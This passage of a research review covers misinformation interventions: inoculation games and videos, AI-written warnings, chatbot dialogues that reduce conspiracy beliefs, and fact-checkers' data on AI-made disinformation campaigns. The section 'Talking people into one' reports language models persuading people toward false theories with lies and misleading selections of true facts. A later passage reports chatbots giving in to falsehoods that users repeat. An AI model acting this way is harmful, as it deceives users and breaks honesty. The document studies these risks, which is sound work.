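In the first study, about 14,000 visitors to the game's website rated false headlines as less reliable after playing than before (d = 0.52). Most had chosen to play, and there was no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (2020) reports a similar result (d = 0.60) from a randomised trial with a control group.

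Videos reach people who would not choose to play a game. Roozenbeek and colleagues made five animated videos of about a minute and a half, each warning about one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or false dichotomies. The videos used humorous, non-political examples, including a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched one of the videos or an unrelated video about freezer burn, then rated social media posts that either used the technique or were neutral versions.

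Watching a video made people better at recognising the technique (d = 0.28 to 0.68). It had smaller effects on how well they told trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and on which posts they said they would share (0.10 to 0.22). The manipulative posts were not necessarily false, so the ratings don't show whether viewers became better at telling true claims from false ones.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them answered one question about which technique a headline used. They recognised the technique about 5% more often than a matched group who had not seen a video. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. Each view cost about five cents.

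The field test probably overstates the videos' effect. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so those who watched for 30 seconds may already have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every headline contained a technique, so someone who had become suspicious of all headlines would also have done well.

People also have to use what they have learned without a prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the video about emotional language in a simulated social media feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). Across four randomised experiments, 3,832 people scrolled as they normally would while the researchers recorded how long they looked at posts and which ones they liked or shared. The video made essentially no difference in feeds of real tweets. It reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts (d = 0.16)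 only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts about that one technique. Adding invented posts that used other techniques removed the effect.

Real tweets with strong emotional language are not always manipulative, so people had no reason to avoid all of them. The failure with invented posts is harder to explain this way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five further studies, with 7,286 people, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognize it, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

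### Better judgement or more doubt

Suppose a resident reads ten true posts about her city and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After playing a game that warns her about false posts, she believes six of the true ones and two of the false ones. A researcher who looked only at the false posts would conclude that the game had halved her belief in them. But she believes two fewer posts of each kind, so she has become harder to convince without getting better at telling true posts from false ones.

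Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It calls discernment "discrimination" and the tendency to call everything true or everything false "response bias". One measure of discrimination is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 means she is guessing, and 1 means she always rates the true headline higher.

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with this method and concluded that *Bad News* mostly made players more doubtful. According to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), players' ability to tell true from false did not improve significantly in the trial behind *Good News about Bad News* (d = 0.09), but their tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.47. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) notes that this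 trial included three true tweets whose ratings the original article did not report. It also presents new data showing an increase in general doubt, with little if any improvement in telling true from false.

Making people doubt news in general can do more harm than good because most people see far more true news than false. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, a game that lowers belief in every headline by 10 percentage points prevents 19 true beliefs for each false one. However, *Countering Misinformation* notes that people do not seem to start doubting things that are obviously true.

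One Indian study of 1,002 people seemed to be an exception, with a clear gain in discrimination (d = 0.45). But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve (d = 0.04), and the data were about ten times as likely if the game had no effect as if it had one. Players did not become significantly more doubtful either, so this experiment does not support the claim that the game causes general doubt. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but not a very small one.

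Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis using the same method. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. According to *AI Watchdog*, it also found no sign of general distrust. The team includes Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who helped develop some of the interventions, while Higham worked on both critical analyses. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, presents the meta-analysis as the supporters' answer to the charge that inoculation changes only people's biases.

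A small real improvement would explain most of the results on both sides. Seabrooke and colleagues list 14 earlier experiments on *Bad News*, and where they give a figure for discrimination, it is nearly always positive but no higher than 0.2. An effect of that size would often go undetected in samples of one or two hundred people but would show up in a pooled analysis of thousands. Many of the experiments had no control group, though, so practice with the test may account for some of the improvement.

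### How quickly the protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on how the effects of inoculation decay. Its five experiments tested three kinds of inoculation on 11,759 people: a text warning about the misleading petition on climate change, the game *Bad News*, and a video about emotional language. Some participants received a booster after about nine days. The table shows the effect sizes relative to people who were not inoculated.

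| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The measures differed between formats, so the rows are not directly comparable. The text's effect faded by almost half in eight days, but some of it remained after a month. Repeating the text seemed to help, although the difference between one exposure and two was not statistically significant. The game's effect was no longer clear after nine days, and a second game did not restore it. The video's effect held up best in this experiment, but Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that the effects of games and videos lost statistical significance within two weeks without a booster.

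For the video, the researchers compared three boosters. Repeating the original video or reminding people of the threat gave effects of about 0.25, hardly more than no booster. A video that reminded people how emotional manipulation works, without warning of danger, gave 0.44. Across the experiments, people's memory of the inoculation predicted its effect better than their motivation to resist did.

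This fits poorly with McGuire's theory, which gives a central role to the feeling of threat. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* (2023) also found that knowledge of how persuasion works explained the improvement, whereas a feeling of threat did not. Threat may still matter at first, by making people pay attention to the refutation.

If inoculation fades mainly because people forget the warning, it has the same weakness as correction, as the retrieval account predicts. Maertens and colleagues suggest that warnings about specific content are easier to remember than warnings about techniques, and easier to connect with the falsehood when people encounter it. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the warnings that seem to last longest require them to know which falsehoods are coming.

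### Warnings written by AI

Language models might be able to write specific warnings quickly enough. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested this in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), with 4,293 registered American voters in August 2024, before the presidential election. They chose five rumours, including claims that hackers had broken into election technology and that voter rolls were full of fraudulent names. Half the participants read a short warning about one of the rumours, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The others read an article on remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart.

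Average belief in the rumour, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who had not read the warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had (d = 0.23). The effect was smaller after a week but still significant. It appeared among Republicans, Democrats and independents, and there was no sign that the warning backfired.

The warnings mostly prevented new belief rather than reducing existing belief. The article on voter rolls was the most persuasive, raising belief by one point without the warning and by only 0.05 with it. The article about late changes in vote totals persuaded nobody, and the warning against it had no effect.

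Linegar and colleagues conclude that warnings written by AI alone worked as well as those written with human help, but their evidence is indirect. They refined the model's instructions by reviewing drafts about voter fraud, then used the same instructions for the other rumours without reviewing the results. They therefore compared warnings about different rumours, not two versions of the same warning, and each rumour had only about a fifth of the participants.

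The researchers also gave the model official facts about election security and the article that participants would go on to read. It might not have this help in practice. Speed is less of an obstacle than before, but someone still has to spot each rumour and find the relevant facts before the public sees the rumour.

### Warnings about persuasion by AI

Warnings can also be about the technology itself. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots instructed to change their political views. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political topics in the second. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice explaining that people can instruct such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present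 only one side of an issue.

The notice reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Because the original change was modest, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the housing experiment and 3 in the other. Telling participants exactly which position the chatbot would defend did not help further. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The notice warned people but gave them no weakened argument or refutation, so the experiments tested only the first part of McGuire's recipe. It took almost no effort to provide and did not require anyone to predict what the chatbot would argue. But the experiments concerned opinions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and Orchinik and Rand caution that factual beliefs may respond differently. The experiments also did not test whether the notice would make people resist a chatbot that was giving them accurate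 information. That is a serious possibility, because a general warning in the deepfake experiments made people less likely to believe a genuine confession.

### Campaigns against a narrative

Most large campaigns have taught people to recognise manipulation techniques. In July 2024, the company Moonshot worked with Google and its unit Jigsaw to show Ukrainians videos about emotional manipulation, taking information out of context, and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). According to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine*, viewers became 8.7% better on average at recognising a technique in a headline, and 17.8% better after the astroturfing video. Earlier campaigns produced gains of 5.4% in Germany, 1.8% in Indonesia, and 1.5% across five EU countries. These are the campaigners' own figures, and they measure recognition of techniques, not belief in any Russian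 narrative.

In autumn 2022, Jigsaw targeted specific narratives with videos about Ukrainian refugees, shown in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. After asking local fact-checkers, charities and academics which stories were emerging, it chose two: that refugees were to blame for the rising cost of living, and that they were violent. Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* reports that the videos reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in the first two weeks.

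In its account, Jigsaw reports that viewers became better at spotting disinformation tactics, but gives no figure. It does not report whether they became less likely to blame refugees for high prices or to see them as dangerous. The campaign therefore shows that designers can identify a narrative early and reach millions of people with a warning about it, but not that the warning makes them less likely to believe it.

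The election experiment comes closer to testing a narrative, because the five rumours all support the idea that American elections are rigged. Reading a warning about one of them raised people's confidence that officials would count votes accurately across the country by 0.19 points on the 0-to-10 scale. A week later this gain was no longer significant, although belief in the specific rumour was still lower. Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts can counter a particular rumour but not a more ingrained distrust of elections. They had also predicted that a warning about one rumour would lower belief in the others, which could protect people from a whole narrative, but they left that result out of the paper for lack of space.

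## Experiments in which AI argues for or against a falsehood

Someone who writes a warning has to guess what people will hear, but a believer in a conversation can explain what convinced her. A resident who believes the water rumour may care little about the laboratory test and a great deal about the dismissed chemist, in which case a fact-check of claim 1 misses her reason. In a conversation she can bring up the chemist, read a reply, and move on to the missing records and whatever else makes the rumour convincing to her. If the mental-model account is right, this should also make it harder for the remaining claims to fill the gap, because she can raise them too.

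Few fact-checkers have time for such conversations, and nobody knows enough about every rumour. Language models don't have the same time limits and can provide at least some information about most rumours, so psychologists have used them to test the idea. Others have used the same method to spread falsehoods.

### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they used general arguments against a conspiracy theory. Believers hold the same theory for different reasons, and often know more details about it than the sceptics who argue with them.

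Their American participants, recruited online, described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each description in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it 50 or higher then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. A control group talked to it about firefighters, American health care, or cats and dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

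Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not changed significantly when measured again after ten days and after two months. By contrast, the fact-check about migrants and the NHS had lost its effect after 16 days.

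The effect sizes (d = 1.15 and 0.79) look far larger than the 0.4 to 0.5 typical of corrections, but part of the difference arises because everyone started in the top half of the scale and their ratings were close together, which inflates d.

The first experiment also tested whether the conversation affected belief in other conspiracy theories, by having participants rate 15 well-known ones before and after. Belief in the ones they had initially accepted fell by 9.4 points among people who discussed their own theory with the model and by 3.3 points in the control group. This difference of about 6 points was roughly a third of the effect on the theory they discussed, and most of it remained after two months. The result is better than the pandemic fact-checks achieved with unrelated claims, but those participants read short articles that did not address their own reasons for believing the claims.

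In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan summarises it in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had not screened participants consistently with the published description, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The corrected results still show a fall of about 20% that lasted two months, as well as spillover, but the exact figures above come from the original version. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. This is useful because most of the other replications share authors with the original.

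### Why the conversations work

A chatbot may persuade people because it seems neutral, is polite, writes a lot, or makes good arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, the first using GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Version | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
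| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to persuade them | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | GPT-4 | 13.3 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
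| One tailored message, no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it used more stories and appeals to empathy. This agrees with Ecker, Butler and Hamby's finding that a correction is no more effective when told as a story. However, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the standard effect, so some of the other features may matter a little.

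The version of the experiment most relevant to narratives left participants' evidence out of the statement they rated. In the original procedure, the statement often included that evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that a participant had given up one detail. When the statement left it out, belief fell just as much, so participants had become less convinced of the theory itself, not only of the claims supporting it. But the AI made about 26 factual claims in a standard conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that refuting one claim would be enough to reduce belief in a theory.

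The back-and-forth seems to matter less than the content. A single message written in reply to a person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, although the true figure could be from 58% to about 100%. In the 955-person experiment in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the effect did not depend on people knowing that they were talking to a machine.

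Other experiments tested theories that people might hold for political reasons or out of prejudice. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Conversations that answered each person's specific claim reduced belief more than simply stating that the claim was wrong. Appealing to people's values worked no better than giving them information. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

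These experiments do not compare a tailored reply with a good general fact-check of the same length. A fact-checking organisation would most want that comparison, because a general article takes less work to check and can serve everybody.

### Theories about events that have just happened

The models have plenty of evidence to use against old theories, since people have been refuting them for decades, but a new rumour is harder to refute. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with people who suspected a conspiracy behind a recent event. One experiment, with 472 people, took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Another, with 1,042 people, took place 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

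In both experiments, conversations with a model lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. They also lowered it more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second. The list did not argue against any theory, so part of that difference may come from arguing against the theory at all rather than from tailoring the argument to the person.

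Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for facts and asking them questions. Belief in a conspiracy fell about half as much as it did with older theories, and trust in the official explanation did not rise.

The researchers also tested whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later rumours. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, the odds that participants thought only a select few would ever know the truth were about half as high among those who had discussed the first attempt with the model. In the Kirk experiment, however, about a month after their conversations, participants were just as likely as the control group to suspect a conspiracy behind an attack on a church in Michigan, although they scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. The Kirk study deserves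 more weight because it was larger and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so it remains doubtful that the effect carries over to new events.

### Talking people into one

Persuading with facts might favour the truth, because true accounts have more facts behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except in one experiment where they told the model to use only accurate arguments. Fact-checking software rated the accuracy of the models' claims and classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

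| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

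On average, the models were about as good at spreading a false theory as at refuting one. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People also rated the misleading version of GPT-4o as more informative and less adversarial than the honest one, probably because it agreed with something they half believed. In the first experiment, conversations promoting a theory also raised belief in theories that had not been discussed, and conversations refuting one lowered it.

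GPT-5.2 was the exception, complying in only 21% of conversations when told to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly refuses the task. The experiment did not test whether a determined user could get around the refusal.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the persuasive effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. Promoting a theory under this instruction still raised belief by 4.6 points. Even when the model could lie, most of its claims were true, and the conversations with the most accurate claims were still persuasive. The model chose suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side so that they implied something false.

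Only a counter-narrative could answer such a conversation, because checking it claim by claim would turn up little to correct, just as it would with the water rumour if every claim in it were true.

Correction worked well, however. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People who had only heard arguments against their theory were 12.1 points below their starting level, so the false conversation may still have had some influence. The gap could also be due to differences between the corrective conversation and the ordinary one. The correction came within minutes, with an admission that the AI had misled them, and it answered each false claim. Someone misled by a chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get any of these.

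The effect on people's willingness to share the theories was much more lopsided. In the last experiment, which used the four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After a model argued against a theory, the share who would publicly post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant, even though private belief had often risen a lot. People seem to be more careful about what they post than about what they believe. That care protects the public less when people who want to spread a rumour can have a model write the posts.

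### Persuasive models and accurate ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger study of what makes models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. These issues were matters of opinion, such as whether a policy is a good idea, not conspiracy theories.

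The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values, or provide facts and evidence. Providing facts worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the model information about the person added less than one point. This is consistent with the case for tailoring, because every participant could tell the model their reasons during the conversation anyway.

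The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

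The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of the models' efforts to persuade, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Models that try to produce as many facts as possible may run out of true ones. When arguing for conspiracy theories, by contrast, the models became much less persuasive if false claims were banned, presumably because accurate facts mostly count against the theories.

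A company's safeguards apply only to its own models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model, which anyone can download and run, to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made it about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Stronger systems may also out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions.

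Conversations also persuaded people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Just the Facts* found a much smaller advantage for conversation, probably because its single message replied to each person's own reasons, while the 200-word message made the same kind of argument to everybody. A month later, about 40% of a conversation's effect on political opinions remained. The effect was less durable than the one on conspiracy beliefs, but more durable than that of most fact-checks.

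### Readers' own judgement

Lowering belief in a falsehood does not necessarily help people tell true from false. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, about 1% of participants named a theory that was true, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, but there were too few of them to conclude much from this. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true, so the risk of misleading people was probably low in that setting.

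In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model that newer ones have since replaced. It correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

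These AI fact-checks did not improve readers' discernment, while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 percentage points, mostly by making readers more confident in true headlines. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when the AI called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when the AI was unsure about them. Readers may have taken "I can't confirm this" as a sign that the headline might be true.

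The main weakness was that ChatGPT 3.5 could not look up recent news. Newer systems can search the web, which should fix many of the errors on true headlines, but the trials with newer models do not repeat DeVerna's test. They measure belief in theories that are nearly all false, so they don't test whether AI verdicts help readers tell true news from false. The lesson about uncertainty may still apply, because checkers often cannot know whether a breaking story is true.

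Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested whether discussing news with an AI helps people spot fakes without it. Over a month, 67 people judged whether headlines paired with images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o connected to a search engine, and then judged new pairs on their own. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%, mainly because they missed more fakes.

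Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the AI. However, all 67 participants used it, so we don't know whether people without it would also have got worse, perhaps from boredom. The researchers had also removed the items that the AI got wrong, so people never saw it make a mistake and had no reason to check its answers. The evidence that people did not improve is stronger than the evidence that they got worse. The lack of improvement weakens the hope that an AI which refutes some false claims will prepare people to judge later ones, although the conversations were meant to persuade people, not to teach them a method.

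### Who would talk to a correcting chatbot

In all the conversation experiments, researchers paid people to take part. This let them assign people to conversations at random, which is a sensible way to test whether an argument works on someone who reads it. It can't show how many people would start such a conversation on their own. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote in 2024 that few committed believers were likely to. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges and went on for seven on average, but they were already taking a survey.

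The number of people reached can matter more than the effect on each person. Suppose 100 residents believe the water rumour, and a conversation lowers a participant's belief by 15 points. If two of them have that conversation, average belief in the group falls by 0.3 points. A fact-check that lowers a reader's belief by only 5 points lowers the average by 2 points if 40 of them read it.

The people who ask an AI may not be the ones who most need to. In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Americans used ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, younger people and those already familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to find what they read credible. When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts, about half looked at nearly all of them and the rest looked at very few.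 Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT had called them false. They chose to look rather than being assigned to, so they may just have been more trusting readers.

Distrust of AI is less of an obstacle once a conversation has begun. In data pooled from three experiments, *Just the Facts* estimates that people with low trust in AI still lowered their belief in their theory by nearly 11 points. Belief also fell, by 8 points, among people who said their theory was very or extremely important to their view of the world. However, people who hold a theory and fill in surveys for money may be less attached to it than those who go to meetings about it.

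Public chatbots also have no instruction to argue against a falsehood, and a believer might repeat a claim until the chatbot agrees. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes tests in which seven models agreed with a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest bringing the arguments to people, for example through search engines that answer conspiracy-related searches or AI accounts that reply to social media posts. The strong result for a single tailored message makes this more plausible, since a reply can address the reasons someone gives in a post without needing a response. But that person would see the reply in public, among people who may agree with them, and from an account they did not ask to hear from. The experiments so far took place in private, with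 people who had agreed to take part.

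## What AI-made false narratives look like in the field

Researchers chose what people read in the experiments, but in the field the effect of AI-made falsehoods also depends on how many there are, who sees them, and whether they support the same narrative. Observers can see only part of this. Fact-checkers keep some of the most regular records, but these cover only the claims they check, which are a small and unrepresentative part of what circulates.

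### What fact-checkers have counted

Full Fact suspected AI in four of its fact-checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). By October 2026, AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026).

The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys its network of fact-checkers by questionnaire. For EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), 38 organisations reported 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025. Of these, 252 (16%) dealt with content made or altered with AI, a record at the time. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), from the maker of a checking tool, covers a worldwide sample of 3,876 fact-checked claims from January to July 2026, 32% of which involved AI.

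These figures all suggest that AI now accounts for a large share of fact-checkers' work, but they don't give a rate of growth. Full Fact's earlier figures are monthly counts, while its latest is a share. EDMO extended its monitoring to more countries outside the EU in July 2026 (EDMO, *FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026), so its later shares will not be directly comparable with December's.

A rising share can also have several causes. Suppose an organisation completes 60 checks a month, and 6 of them involve AI one year and 15 the next. More AI fakes may be circulating, readers may be asking about them more often, or checkers may have become better at recognising them. The share also doesn't measure how many people saw each fake, since one with ten million views counts the same as one with a thousand.

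Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examines 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Researchers from Full Fact and the University of Westminster judged that 94 of the items gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They judged that 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as social unrest, financial loss or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. At least 48 items were therefore substantively false or misleading but unlikely to lead to a specific harm.

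In this scheme, an item can do harm directly, as when somebody loses money to a scam, or by adding to the *cumulative effect* of seeing the same or similar claims repeatedly. One fake photograph of brown tap water might change nobody's mind, but a resident who has seen forty posts about the water may come to distrust the company. This fits the evidence that repeating a statement makes it seem truer, though there is less evidence that different claims for the same narrative add up in this way. The researchers judged the potential for such effects but did not measure them.

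They also describe their 112 items as a snapshot. People are more likely to notice and report a fake that is popular or alarming, so harmful items may be overrepresented in the sample. A second bias may work in the opposite direction, because the sample can't include fakes so convincing that nobody suspects AI.

### Many fakes for one account

EDMO's December brief describes a narrative built from many separate items, in which the European Union is an unpopular, weak autocracy with corrupt and hypocritical leaders. These are some of the items that supported it:

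- Posts presented protests in Bulgaria, which were about corruption, as a demand to leave the EU.
- Other posts called the EU's fine on X an act of censorship, although the EU had imposed it over the platform's blue checkmarks, its lack of transparency and researchers' access to data.
- AI-made content and old, unrelated videos exaggerated farmers' protests into a "rebellion against the EU".
- Posts presented a limit of €10,000 on cash payments as the end of financial freedom.
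- An AI-made image showed Kaja Kallas, a vice-president of the European Commission known for opposing Russia, as a Soviet pioneer.

The protests in Bulgaria, the EU's fine against X and the farmers' protests were all real. Much of the falsehood was in the posts' interpretation of these events, illustrated with AI-generated content. A fact-checker can show that a video of a farmers' protest is AI-generated, but a reader who accepts the correction can still see the real protest as part of a rebellion.

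Another false narrative in December was that Muslims threaten Christmas in Europe while politicians do nothing. Misleading videos supposedly showed Muslims attacking Christmas markets or destroying trees, and AI-made content added to the fear. EDMO notes that this narrative returns every Christmas. Fact-checkers could therefore prepare a warning months in advance, which they can rarely do for a single claim.

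EDMO's editors grouped these items into narratives afterwards, so the grouping does not show that anyone planned them together. According to the brief, people share AI-made content so widely mainly because it can earn money from social media engagement and because it polarises debate to the benefit of extremists or hostile states. Someone who only wants the money may make a fake about the EU because the previous one did well, and still strengthen the narrative.

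### Operation Overload

Other campaigns are clearly organised, such as Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, a Russian influence campaign active since 2023. Its operators put a news organisation's stolen logo on a fake video or image, spread it on Telegram and X, and then email newsrooms and fact-checkers to ask whether it is real. According to Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the operators want a real news outlet to publish the content, even with the word "FAKE" across it. They probably also aim to use up fact-checkers' time.

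The first edition of *Operation Overload*, published in June 2024 by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, found that the operators had contacted more than 800 organisations. By then, fact-checkers had published over 250 debunks of the campaign's content, giving the operators some of the publicity they wanted.

CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech counted 230 different pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, an increase from about 19 a month to about 70. They attribute the increase to free AI tools, which helped to make most of the later pieces. In one video, Isabelle Bourdon, a French university lecturer, seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. The operators had cloned her voice and used real footage from her university's YouTube channel, in which she was discussing a prize she had won.

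The volume of email is less certain. The researchers recorded over 700 emails for CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report, while Gilbert reports up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients. Multiplying 700 by 240 gives 168,000, so the larger figure probably assumes that every recipient got every email. Debunk.org, one of the recipients, analysed the 339 emails it had received and reports in *AI-powered propaganda* that over 80% of the visual material was disinformation and over half was altered or AI-generated.

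The operators often make several kinds of content for the same story, such as a video, an image and a fake website. Researchers call this "content amalgamation". One fact-check can cover all the content for a story. In the summer of 2026 the campaign used a different approach against German state and local elections. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the German research centre CeMAS found 141 different videos about the elections in two months. The videos made false accusations, including murder, corruption, fraud and addiction, against 53 politicians from five parties, none of which was the AfD.

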